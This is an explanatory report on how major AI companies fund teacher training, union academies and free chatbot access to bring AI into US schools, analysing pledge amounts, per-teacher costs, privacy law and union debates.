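# How technology companies use funding, lobbying and teacher training to bring AI into schools

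## How technology enters American schools

In 2025 and 2026, four American technology companies, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get schools to adopt artificial intelligence sooner by paying for teacher training, giving away accounts for their chatbots and backing legislation. In the United States, most of this effort concerned K-12 education, which runs from kindergarten through high school (roughly ages 5 to 18).

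Technology companies have sold or given schools hardware, software and online services, known as ed tech, since the first personal computers of the late 1970s. Google had the strongest position in this market before chatbots arrived. Its low-cost Chromebook laptops made up 59% of the mobile devices shipped to US schools in 2025, according to consultants' figures in The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, and many teachers already set and collected work through its Classroom software. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable presence in schools. The companies all needed approval from someone with the authority to give it, and in American education many different people and bodies hold that authority.

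### Who decides

No national ministry chooses textbooks or software. The U.S. Department of Education, in *Federal Role in Education*, describes schooling as mainly a state and local responsibility: states and communities develop curricula and set the requirements for graduation. Congress goes further and forbids the department to mandate a curriculum, as USAFacts explains in *How does the federal government support education?*

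The school district, the public authority that runs local schools, is the most important body for a company trying to get a product into schools. Districts hire staff, set salaries, buy supplies and bargain with unions, while states write the legal framework and distribute revenue, according to the Hoover Institution's *Key Facts on Fiscal Federalism and Education*. There are more than 13,000 districts. Natasha Singer, who covers school technology for the New York Times, said in PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026) that each was taking its own approach to AI.

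Her two main examples had very different results. Miami-Dade County in Florida, the third-largest district, has a sophisticated technology department, whose staff spent months comparing chatbots from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few others. They typed abusive messages to test the responses and tried to make the chatbots give away answers. They chose Google's Gemini, trained more than 1,000 teachers and then opened it to more than 100,000 high school students. Los Angeles, the second-largest district, hired a start-up with no track record to build a chatbot named Ed. The start-up could not build such a system for so large a district, questions arose about its handling of pupils' personal information, and federal prosecutors later brought charges of defrauding investors. Most of the other 13,000 districts are far smaller, and few are likely to spare staff for months of testing, which leaves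 them more dependent on what a vendor tells them.

States have less to do with individual purchases, but a state law applies to every district at once. The Next Web reports that Code.org, a nonprofit that Microsoft and Google funded, helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science. State laws can also work against the industry. A new Iowa law limits digital instruction to 60 minutes a school day from kindergarten through fifth grade.

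The federal government supplied only 11.6% of the $994.9 billion that schools received in fiscal 2024, while states supplied 45.2% and local sources 43.2%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026). The federal share ranged from 6.3% in New Jersey to 22.7% in Mississippi, so federal priorities matter more in some states than in others. President Trump has made AI one of those priorities through an executive order that favours its use across school subjects.

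Teachers' unions bargain with districts over pay and conditions, and they also train their members. The largest, the National Education Association, has 3 million members. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), whose New York City affiliate is the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), has 1.8 million. Unions do not buy classroom software, but they can introduce teachers in many districts to a company's product, even if the company has no sales contract with any of those districts. This reach helps explain why Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund the AFT's training centre, the National Academy for AI Instruction.

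### Who pays for teacher training

Districts usually pay for teacher training from the same state and local budgets that cover buildings and buses. The main federal contribution is a grant programme called Title II-A, worth $2.19 billion in fiscal 2026. That is about $550 for each of the country's roughly 4 million teachers, to cover every subject and every kind of training. School systems have little other money to spare, since they spent $983.7 billion in fiscal 2024, nearly everything they took in.

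Even the $550 is insecure. The U.S. Department of Education's *FY 2027 President's Budget* requested nothing for Title II-A. The administration proposed to merge it and 16 other programmes into a single block grant of about $2 billion, cutting their combined funding by about 70%, according to Learning Forward's *President's budget proposal would slash funding for professional learning* (2026). In June 2026 a House spending bill also proposed to end the formula money for teacher training. Education Week (2026) noted that Congress had rejected virtually all of the House's similar proposals a year earlier. Proposed cuts do some harm even if they never pass, because a district cannot easily promise its teachers a course next year when the money may not come.

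Schools also lack time for training. Teachers spend the working day with their classes, so schools have to hire substitutes, pay teachers for an extra day or ask them to train in their own time. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) describes a three-hour AFT workshop on AI in San Antonio that teachers attended in their own time, on a Saturday. About 50 came, from a district that employs around 7,000.

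Unions and companies both cite this gap to justify the companies' presence. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Gecker, adding that the union had approached the companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has given a similar reason for the industry's school philanthropy in general: "the public sector has failed to do what it's supposed to do". The gap is real, but policy is partly responsible for it. In 2025 the Trump administration urged companies to pay for AI education, and more than 100 signed up. The following spring, the administration proposed dropping the main public fund for training teachers. Whatever the intention, free training from a company is worth more to a district that has lost its own training budget. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, cautioned that the firms running these programmes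 "have a stake".

### Two privacy laws

Two federal laws govern what a company may do with data about pupils.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, gives parents the right to see their child's education records and generally requires a school to get their consent before it discloses them. A school may share records with an outside company without that consent if the company does work that employees would otherwise do, meets the criteria in the school's yearly notice to parents, stays under the school's direct control in handling the records and uses them only for the agreed purpose, under the conditions in the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*

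The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires online services to notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13. It applies to services directed to these children and to services whose operators know they are collecting such children's data. The Federal Trade Commission says a school may consent in the parents' place, but only if the company collects the data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose.

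Under both laws, then, a school can often give a company access to students' data without asking each family. A school that violates FERPA can lose federal funding, but that penalty "has been enforced exactly zero times", Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Axios' *Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers*. FERPA's protection can also end at graduation, for example when a graduate converts a school Google account into a personal one. The commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 but left out the changes it had proposed for ed tech because, according to the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the Department of Education might soon revise the FERPA regulations and the two sets of rules could conflict. The older guidance on schools therefore still applies.

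### Chatbots, school editions and their users

Each of the four companies has a general chatbot that the public can use with a personal account: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An education edition uses accounts that the school controls, adds settings for administrators and has different data terms. OpenAI sells an education edition, ChatGPT Edu, to schools and universities. Microsoft offers Copilot to schools alongside Minecraft Education, a classroom version of the video game.

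Google let teenagers use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023 but kept it off school accounts for another seven months while it built controls to meet schools' privacy requirements, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). For the school version, Google promised not to train the AI model on users' chats and let a district's technical staff turn Gemini on or off. Administrators can also retrieve chats, even "temporary" ones that disappear from the user's own history, according to Google's 2026 guide for schools.

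These differences in contract and supervision do not guarantee that the chatbot behaves differently with a child. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the school version of Gemini in January 2026 and rated it "High Risk", in part because it treated a sixth grader and a high school senior alike, according to the group's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*.

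Much of the later dispute depends on whether students or teachers are using the tool. Student-facing AI means tools that students use themselves. In one Miami-Dade English class, students wrote a few paragraphs on fate and free will in *Oedipus Rex*, used Gemini to check whether their thesis was sound and their examples good enough, then revised the work and handed it in to the teacher. Teacher tools are for staff only. A teacher in San Antonio used chatbots to translate reading passages into Spanish or Pashto and rewrite them for weaker readers. Broward County, Florida, gave Copilot to thousands of teachers and staff.

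Student and teacher uses of AI are separated more by accounts and permissions than by product, since the same chatbot can serve both groups. Los Angeles disabled one of Google's AI search features on pupils' devices in 2026 but left it available to staff. Weingarten made a similar distinction that year, urging elementary schools to avoid student-facing AI altogether but maintaining that teachers needed to master the tools.

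### From blocking to adopting

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and students began using it for homework almost immediately. During that school year, many educators saw chatbots as cheating tools to ban or block, according to Axios. Within about three years, the prevailing attitude had reversed.

Several things had changed. Students could get around a block on the school network by using their phones, and Singer told PBS that by 2026 most high school students were using AI in their own lives. Education editions gave districts a version they could supervise. The companies also argued that pupils who avoided AI would leave school unprepared for work, which appealed to anxious parents and school boards. The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, lists earlier campaigns for computer, internet, social media, mobile and virtual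 reality literacy, each with much the same promise of better learning and careers. It is hard to say how much each of these changes mattered, but only students' own use of AI would have pushed schools towards chatbots without any effort from the companies.

On 2 January 2026 the New York Times published *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026), which described governments and school systems racing to deploy chatbots, partly at the urging of American companies. It covered national deals abroad and the adoptions in Miami-Dade and Broward. Singer reported that teachers had few rigorous studies of the effects to go on. Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, told her the field now had to find out "what's working and what's not working". As a cautionary precedent, Singer cited One Laptop per Child, an international programme to give pupils computers, which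 did not improve academic results in the hundreds of Peruvian schools that economists studied.

Later that month, Axios described the same events as a contest for customers. Within a week, Microsoft had offered free AI training and premium software to educators and college students, Anthropic had announced tools and training for more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries, and Google had added practice tests for the SAT, a college admissions exam, to Gemini. "Youth habits drive markets," said Tammy Wincup, the head of the school safety software firm Securly, who thought most AI companies wanted both to improve education and to win lasting loyalty to their products. That seems a fair description of the incentives. The two aims can be compatible, but they conflict when a school would be better off with a rival's product or with none.

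By late 2026 large districts and Google were in open dispute over AI in schools. New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI in September, and in November Google announced that schools could not use its search engine without the AI features, which a Los Angeles school board member called an attempt to "hold school districts hostage", as Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* On 1 December parents from eight states asked a federal court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

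### The channels

Companies reach schools by eight main routes:

- grants and in-kind contributions, meaning gifts of software or staff time to which the donor assigns a money value
- union academies, in which a union trains its members with company funds
- courses that the companies run themselves, such as the free AI training that Google promised in February 2026 to all 6 million US educators
- free accounts for teachers and pupils
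- default settings, the state a product is in until an administrator changes it
- campaigns to put AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use and judge AI, into the curriculum
- lobbying in Congress and the state legislatures
- agreements with governments outside the United States

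## How much the companies have pledged

Grants and gifts of technology are the easiest of these channels to see, because companies announce them in large round numbers. The education pledges that the four companies made between July 2025 and September 2026 had a stated value of more than $5 billion. Microsoft pledged more than $4 billion and Google $1 billion. Both totals include colleges and other recipients as well as schools, and technology as well as cash.

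### The main pledges

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) promised to donate more than $4 billion in money and technology over five years to K-12 schools, community and technical colleges, and nonprofits worldwide, through a new unit called Microsoft Elevate. Microsoft also made grants to both national teachers' unions. Gecker reported that it gave $12.5 million over five years to the AFT's National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy) and $325,000 to the National Education Association. The association planned to spend its grant on short online courses and train at least 10,000 members within the school year.

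Google followed in August 2025 with a pledge of $1 billion over three years for "American education", in an announcement addressed mainly to college students. A month later, in *CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce*, Pichai (2025) said $150 million of the sum would go to grants for AI education and digital wellbeing. He named two recipients: Code.org, which would get $3 million to rework its curriculum, and the Flourish Fund, which would get $2 million for nonprofits that help young people leaving foster care prepare for work.

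Google has not disclosed the cost of its largest promise to teachers, a three-year agreement to offer AI training to all 6 million educators in US schools and colleges. Its partner is ISTE+ASCD, a professional organisation for teachers that focuses on technology. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, would say only that it was "a sizable investment", according to Route Fifty's *New Google partnership a ‘sizable investment’ in AI for teachers* (2026). Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, discloses only some amounts. In September 2026 it committed $4 million to the nonprofit Digital Promise to deliver Google's own training series, according to Johnson's *Expanding free AI training for educators* (2026). Three months earlier, Google (2026) had announced new funding for three other education organisations without saying how much each would receive.

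OpenAI described its pledge in more detail than the other companies. Its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) divides the $10 million for the Academy into $8 million of direct funding and $2 million of in-kind resources. Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year, according to CBS News's *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*. The Academy's "five-year, $23 million" budget therefore combines five years of funding from two companies with one year from Anthropic, and counts OpenAI's in-kind resources as money.

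| Donor and date | Amount | Period | Recipient | Cash and in-kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2025 | More than $4 billion | 5 years | Schools, community and technical colleges, nonprofits worldwide | Both, with no split given | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, July 2025 (part of the $4 billion) | $12.5 million | 5 years | The Academy | No split given | Gecker |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $325,000 | Not stated | National Education Association | Grant | Gecker |
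| Google, August 2025 | $1 billion | 3 years | US education and job training, chiefly colleges | $150 million in grants; no split given for the rest | Pichai |
| Google, February 2026 | Undisclosed | 3 years | Training through ISTE+ASCD | Not stated | Route Fifty |
| Google.org, June 2026 | Undisclosed | Not stated | aiEDU, ISTE, Renaissance Philanthropy | Not stated | Google |
| Google.org, September 2026 | $4 million | Not stated | Digital Promise | Not stated | Johnson |
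| OpenAI, July 2025 | $10 million | 5 years | The Academy | $8 million cash, $2 million in-kind | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | $500,000 | First year | The Academy | Not stated | CBS News |

The grants with a stated sum and a named recipient in school education add up to about $28 million: $21 million for the Academy (excluding OpenAI's services), $4 million for Digital Promise, $3 million for Code.org and $325,000 for the National Education Association. This is well under 1% of the headline figure, though it is a minimum, because Google's promised $150 million in grants must have other recipients.

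The amounts the companies have actually paid are harder to establish. In December 2026, 17 months after the announcement, Microsoft's impact page, which lists its commitments, still described the $4 billion as a sum for "the next five years" and gave no figure for the amount delivered. Anthropic's first year has ended, and there is little sign of a second payment. In September, Education Week (2026) still gave the Academy's total as $23 million, a figure that does not include a second payment, although the newspaper may have repeated the original number.

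### How companies count a gift

Unlike a cash grant, a free software licence can be valued in at least three ways: by its list price, by what the recipient would otherwise have spent, or by what it costs the company to supply.

If a company gives a million students a year's subscription to a chatbot that normally sells for $20 a month, the gift is worth $240 million at list price. If only one student in twenty would have bought the subscription, the gift saves students $12 million. The company's cost is mostly the computing power the students use. That is a real expense, unlike supplying extra copies of a word processor, but it could be far below $240 million if many students rarely log in. A donor that wants a large total will prefer the list price. Neither Microsoft nor Google said in its announcement how it had calculated its figure.

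Google's $1 billion pledge includes cloud computing credits and the value of paid AI tools that it gives to college students, according to Cai's *Google commits US$1bn for AI training at US universities*. The main student offer was a free 12-month subscription for people aged 18 and over, so very few school pupils could have used it. Gecker's account of the pledge also includes free access for US high schools to Gemini for Education, the school version of Google's chatbot. But Google had said in August that educational institutions around the world could already use that product at no additional cost. If Google counts this access toward the $1 billion, part of the pledge is the value of a product it was already giving away.

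Companies also announce the same money more than once. In September 2024 Google.org gave ISTE+ASCD $10 million, which Education Week (2024) described as part of a $25 million package. ISTE+ASCD (2024) called the same grant part of Google's $75 million AI Opportunity Fund, while Google said that the package "builds on" the fund. Adding the three figures gives $110 million, but the true total is between $75 million and $100 million, depending on whose description is right. Renewals can also make totals harder to work out. Google's June 2026 announcement covered three organisations, including aiEDU, a nonprofit that helps schools prepare for AI, but aiEDU dates its renewed support from March of that year.

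"AI education" can mean almost any kind of training. In June 2026 Google committed at least $50 million to training American workers, or $166 per worker (Amir, 2026, *Google is spending $50 million on 'growing the next generation'*). In November OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people, with priority for those neither studying nor working. These may be good uses of money, but neither sum pays for anything in a school.

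### Microsoft Elevate's $4 billion

Microsoft pledged $4 billion in "cash and AI and cloud technology", though TechRadar described it as a plain cash gift in *Microsoft is spending $4 billion to push AI in schools*. Microsoft did not say how much would be cash and how much technology, how the total would be divided among schools, colleges and nonprofits, or what share would stay in the United States. The pledge could therefore include a large programme of school grants, or a small one alongside free software for charities.

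Microsoft's earlier giving suggests that technology could make up most of Elevate's promised total. In 2016 the company promised nonprofits and university researchers $1 billion worth of cloud computing over three years (Meyer, 2016, *Microsoft’s $1bn Cloud Giveaway Is More Than Just Philanthropy*). It also reported that it and its employees had donated over $650 million that year, including $465 million in cloud services and $142 million from employees' fundraising, according to 3BL Media's *Microsoft and Its Employees Donated Over $650 Million*. That leaves about $40 million for everything else. The mix may have changed in ten years, but Microsoft has not offered a similar breakdown for Elevate.

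It is also unclear how much of the $4 billion is new. Spread evenly over five years, the pledge comes to $800 million a year. Yet Microsoft's *The 2024 Impact Summary* (2024) reported $4.7 billion of "donated and discounted technology" for nonprofits, libraries and museums in a single fiscal year, before Elevate existed. According to The NonProfit Times' *AI Tools Unveiled At Microsoft Nonprofit Summit*, Elevate's president, Justin Spelhaug, promised more than $5 billion of "discounts, donations, and grants" within the next year at a Microsoft conference for nonprofits, which is more than the entire five-year pledge.

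Discounts probably explain most of the difference. If Microsoft sells a charity a $100 licence for $40, it can count the $60 discount as giving and the $40 as revenue. The five-year pledge refers only to donations, so it may well be the stricter measure. But Elevate took over the work of Microsoft Philanthropies, which was already giving away cash and software. Without an earlier figure calculated the same way, outsiders can't tell whether the pledge is an increase.

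Microsoft put its "technology support, donations, and sales" for schools, community colleges and nonprofits into one unit, Elevate, which makes its gifts harder to separate from its sales. It promised to reinvest a share of the profits in nonprofit programmes. A district that receives free software from Elevate is also a potential customer of the unit, so a free licence can count as a donation and also serve as a product trial. This is not improper, and a single team may be easier for a school to deal with.

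A few components of the $4 billion are public. Gecker reports that it includes the Academy grant (about 0.3% of the total) and free Copilot for every school district and community college in Washington, Microsoft's home state. Microsoft (2025) added cash grants for that state's schools and community colleges. The commitment is modest for Microsoft. GeekWire noted that the company had spent a record $80 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in its last fiscal year, about 100 times Elevate's yearly average.

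### The cost per teacher

The Academy is easier to assess because it has both a budget and a target. If it spends $23 million to train 400,000 teachers over five years, it will spend $57.50 on each teacher, or $11.50 a year. Without OpenAI's in-kind contribution, the amount falls to $52.50 per teacher. Some of the money will also go on setting up training centres rather than on teaching.

Districts spent over $8,300 per teacher on professional development in 2022, about 3.5% of their budgets, according to *Is Spending on Professional Development Keeping Pace?* (Sparks, 2025). That is roughly 700 times the Academy's $11.50.

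The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Academy, because the district figure covers training in every subject and includes the salaries of instructional coaches. *National Trends in District Spending on Teacher Professional Learning* (Boguslav, Papay and colleagues, 2024) reports that the federal data behind the figure also include some neighbouring costs, such as library services and district-wide testing. Nearly 70% of the spending goes on pay and benefits for district staff. But the data leave out the cost of teachers' own time, and for several districts they gave lower totals than more detailed local studies had. Earlier estimates ranged from $1,400 to $22,000 per teacher.

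None of this changes the conclusion much. $11.50 is less than 1% of even the lowest of those estimates. If each teacher takes a single course, it may be fairer to compare the whole $57.50 with one year of district spending, but that is still only 0.7% of $8,300. If Microsoft paid all of Elevate's $4 billion in cash and spent it only on the 4 million US teachers, each would get $200 a year.

Other programmes have similar budgets. Google.org's 2024 grant to ISTE+ASCD was meant to reach about 200,000 educators, at $50 each. Microsoft's grant to the National Education Association comes to at most $32.50 per member trained. At $50 per person, Google's offer to 6 million educators would cost $300 million, twice what it set aside for grants from its $1 billion. Google presumably expects to spend much less per person, to train far fewer than 6 million, or both.

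Sums this small can pay for a workshop or an online course but not for much coaching, which Boguslav told Sparks is now favoured over one-off workshops. Her team estimated that providing one coach for every ten teachers would cost a district more than $18,000 per teacher. The same sums look cheap, however, as a way to introduce teachers to a product. Microsoft's share of the Academy's budget is $31.25 for each teacher the Academy hopes to train, although the sessions also feature its competitors' tools.

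### Why the companies say they give

Brad Smith gave the fullest justification from any of the four companies, arguing that philanthropy does work the public sector has failed to do. According to The Next Web, he said the industry took on its role when public schools seemed ill-equipped to teach modern subjects, and conceded that public education ought not to work this way. Google.org's head, Maggie Johnson, made a similar case and pointed to the free coding materials Google had supplied to millions of underserved students.

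The AI companies talk more about teachers' influence over the technology. OpenAI said teachers should lead the discussion of how to use AI, and its money would help them do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CBS News that the way educators encounter AI now "will shape teaching for generations to come". That gives public-spirited donors and companies that want customers equally good reason to act early.

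Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacology professor at Georgetown University who studies the drug industry's influence on medicine, took the opposing view, telling Singer that "industry funds what helps industry." Singer had watched Microsoft staff teach about 200 teachers to use Copilot, and the workshop reminded her of seminars that drug companies used to hold for doctors. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told Route Fifty that industry-sponsored training is at its core a "customer acquisition" campaign.

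Some of the people involved partly agree. Phillips said that schools could choose other products but that Google's programme "does come with using our products". Richard Culatta, who heads ISTE+ASCD, acknowledged that Google would like teachers to use its tools. But he argued that the company had come to his organisation for advice on how people learn with AI, and would not have needed it just to explain Gemini.

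The Trump administration did cut public provision in 2025 when it closed the Office of Educational Technology, which Culatta once ran. But a shortage of public money for training does not explain why the companies pay for training in AI in particular. Many districts had also begun training teachers on AI before the Academy existed. RAND, a research organisation, found that the share of districts doing so rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024.

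The terms of a gift are probably better evidence of its purpose than the donor's explanation. OpenAI's in-kind contribution includes credits for its own models and priority access to its technology. Google.org's $4 million pays Digital Promise to deliver a Google course. By contrast, the separate OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, which could use any company's tools or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). None of that money was specifically for schools, but the companies could fund schools on the same terms.

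The Gates Foundation, chaired by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, funds AI in schools but does not sell chatbots. Lake (2026) reported in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* that the foundation committed $1 billion to AI in September 2026, with 40% for education in the United States and abroad. A spokesperson said independent researchers would evaluate the tools before the foundation expanded their use. The funding lends some support to the companies' claim that schools could benefit from AI, and the evaluation plan shows that a donor can make expansion depend on outside evidence.

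The AFT accepted $23 million in corporate money but now wants an alternative to it. In May 2026 the union called on the federal government to develop teacher training independently of AI developers, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). The union also proposed taxing the major technology companies and spending the proceeds on workers whose jobs AI disrupts rather than on schools.

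## The teachers' union academy

The AFT's Academy received the largest of these grants to a named recipient in school education. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, believes the industry that provided the money once set out to replace the union's members. "EdTech tried to kill us. They couldn't," she told a labour conference in January 2024, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a chronology critical of the union's deals. She said the companies had since realised they could not make money without working with educators.

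### How the Academy began

The AFT had been making deals with technology companies for more than three years before it announced the Academy. In January 2022 it licensed NewsGuard, a browser extension meant to help people recognise misinformation, and offered it free to teachers and students. In October 2023 it added free trials of GPTZero, which tries to detect text written by AI. The union paid GPTZero for some of its tools, but it is unclear who paid whom for NewsGuard.

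In December 2023 Microsoft announced a partnership on AI with the AFL-CIO, the federation of unions to which the AFT belongs. The company promised to teach union leaders about the technology, hear workers' views on its design and stay neutral in the federation's organising campaigns. It also planned workshops for the AFT from 2024 to 2026. At a symposium in Chicago in the summer of 2024, teachers learned the basics of chatbots and told Microsoft how they might use them in class, as Singer reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft bankroll new AI training for teachers*. The AFT acknowledged that Microsoft had paid for "a portion of our work" on AI, but did not say how much. OpenAI began working with the union after Weingarten met its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same year.

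The proposal for a permanent training centre came from Roy Bahat, who runs Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in machine learning start-ups. Bahat also teaches at Berkeley's business school and pays dues to an AFT local. He had studied the centres where culinary and building unions train their members, and in January 2025 he pitched Weingarten a version for teachers. On 10 June, Weingarten, Altman and the UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, signed an agreement to launch it. They announced the Academy on 8 July, with Microsoft and Anthropic, at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan. Weingarten later explained that New York was the only place where the union already had anything like the building trades' training centres.

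Weingarten said "We chose our partners" at an event OpenAI hosted, according to the company's transcript, *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026). Nothing in the published history contradicts her, but the person who proposed the centre invests in the same industry.

### Money and control

Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million of the Academy's $23 million, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The Academy could manage without Anthropic's money, but it would lose more than half its budget if Microsoft withdrew. OpenAI's technical help includes connecting AI tools to the Academy's platform and to schools' own learning systems, which goes beyond training teachers and helps put products into schools.

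The AFT leads the Academy. The union's executive council promised educators "robust representation" on the Academy's decision-making bodies in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. The AFT's launch announcement was less specific about who would run the Academy, placing it under the union and "a coalition of public and private stakeholders", and gave Bahat a seat on the board. Neither document gives the number of seats, explains who fills them or rules out seats for the companies. The contracts might settle these questions, but the union had not published them by August 2025, according to the chronology.

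Most of what is known about the terms comes from interviews. Gecker reported that educators design and lead the training, that the sessions include several companies' tools, and that the union owns the materials. John Holleran, an instructor at the Academy, said the funders took no part in developing course content. Their representatives do sometimes visit to answer questions and gather feedback, according to Buyinza's (2026) article for the AFT, *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*

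Teachers' feedback has commercial value. Gerry Petrella, who works on public policy at Microsoft, said companies would benefit from "co-creating" and improving their products with teachers, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, asked "Who's training who?" and argued that teachers who explain how they would use a chatbot give its maker "a wealth of information". Weingarten, however, had wanted teachers to have a say in how companies design these tools, and they can hardly have one without giving feedback. The feedback amounts to influence, rather than unpaid market research, only if teachers get changes they want that the companies would not have made anyway.

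### Inside the training

The Copilot workshop that Singer watched was a preview of the Academy, held at the UFT's headquarters the day before the launch. A Microsoft presenter opened with a video featuring Minecraft. Before trying Copilot, the teachers wrote emails and lesson plans with Khanmigo, an AI tool for schools that Microsoft supports. At the AFT workshop in San Antonio that September, teachers used ChatGPT, Copilot, Khanmigo and another tool designed for schools. They also used Gemini, although Google does not fund the Academy.

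The Academy held a more advanced session in New York on 18 March 2026, which Sparks (2026) described in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*. About 50 teachers came to build agents, AI systems that can work through a task with several steps instead of answering one question at a time.

Each teacher needed a task for the agent. Jing Liang Guan, who teaches science in Brooklyn, wanted the agent to check his lessons for missing content and confusing wording. Lois Torres, a preschool classroom aide, wanted quick suggestions for what to try when a lesson or a way of handling behaviour was not working.

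The teachers then had to give the agent rules and source material. Seth Reznik, a team lead at Microsoft Elevate, said that teachers could use their judgement to narrow the information the AI drew on, making it less likely to invent facts or give facile answers. Some teachers built agents to write letters to parents. They supplied real letters, from which the agent learned to imitate the teacher's style and mention details about particular families. The agent also had to follow district and union guidelines on dealing with parents. It could then draft letters about anything from a field trip to a disciplinary problem and suggest what to do next. Teachers found that agents worked best when the rules and tone were clear and the teachers could point the AI to sources they trusted.

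The hardest part was deciding how much to tell the AI about students. Yasheema Cook, who teaches 12th graders with disabilities, was building agents to write and monitor their individual education plans. She had to describe their needs in enough detail to get useful help without exposing their identities, and the city had not yet issued the AI guidance it had planned for that month. At the Academy's launch, Amelia Vance, a student privacy expert, had suggested asking for reading goals for "a 5th grader with dyslexia" without naming the child (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*). This works for a single request but is harder with an agent that adjusts lessons to a student's daily progress, because details about the student accumulate.

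Some experts also warned that teachers who use AI agents to write letters may become less likely to remember important details about their students.

### Progress towards 400,000 teachers

The Academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten nationwide. There appears to be no public count of how many it has trained so far. Share My Lesson's *National Academy for AI Instruction*, the Academy's page on the AFT's lesson-sharing website, gives the target but no running total.

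To meet the target, the Academy has to train an average of 80,000 teachers a year. That would take 1,600 sessions the size of the one in March, or about 31 a week. Webinars can reach far more people. Weingarten said in March that 1,200 people had signed up for one. The Academy would need about 67 webinars of that size a year, if everyone who signed up attended and nobody came twice. The AFT plans at least two more training hubs, but most of the 400,000 teachers will probably have to learn online. The budget of $57.50 per teacher also suggests this. Weingarten acknowledged that the union lacked the capacity to meet its members' demand.

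It is also unclear what counts as training. The AFT's launch announcement set a goal of "supporting" 400,000 educators, which could include anyone who watched a webinar. A stricter measure would be the number of teachers who earn the credentials and continuing education credits that the Academy promised.

### The National Education Association's grant

The National Education Association accepted an initial $325,000 from Microsoft, less than 3% of what the company promised the AFT. The money pays for online courses that follow an earlier AI series, which reached thousands of members. Educators will also advise the company on the design of its AI tools, according to Microsoft (2025).

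The association's terms on who designs and owns the training were similar to the AFT's. Daaiyah Bilal, its senior director of education policy, told Gecker that the association had tailored the partnership "very surgically" and was mindful of what a company gains by spreading information about its products. A small grant is also easier to give up than one that supports a whole training centre.

Part of the grant supports policy and leadership development at the association's state affiliates, which take part in state debates over AI in schools. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome of those debates. Nothing public suggests that it asked for any policy in return, but paying for a union's policy work, unlike paying for a course, raises the question of whether the money could affect the union's positions.

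### The argument inside the unions

The AFT defended the partnership as "strategic necessity, not blind trust" in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025). The union argued that AI was already affecting lessons, hiring and assessment, and that the federal government did not want to hear from teachers about it. Weingarten's launch-day letter to AFT members added that Republicans had just tried to block all AI regulation for a decade. Without government rules, the union would have to seek concessions from the companies. High-poverty districts were also less likely to train teachers on AI. In 2024, 39% did so, compared with 67% of low-poverty districts, according to RAND figures in K-12 Dive.

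Sean McGarvey, who leads the federation of North American building trades unions, argued at the OpenAI event that unions should learn a new technology and teach it themselves. He said that thirty years ago, painters' union contracts required brushes and rollers even though spray machines had existed for decades. By his account, non-union firms used the machines and won the work with fewer people, and the union lost members.

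This is a good argument for training teachers, but a weaker one for letting these companies pay for it. The building unions run their centres with employers, who need skilled workers. At the same event, Weingarten called it "embarrassing" that teachers' unions and their employers had not done the same. The AFT's partners are instead companies that sell the tools, so they gain little when a teacher learns that a chatbot is wrong for a particular job.

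Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and UFT member, accused the national union of selling out. "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal," she told Singer in an interview that The Next Web quoted. Trevor Griffey, a labour studies lecturer at the University of California, Los Angeles, and vice president of Bahat's AFT local, called such deals "a long-game investment" in turning young people into loyal customers.

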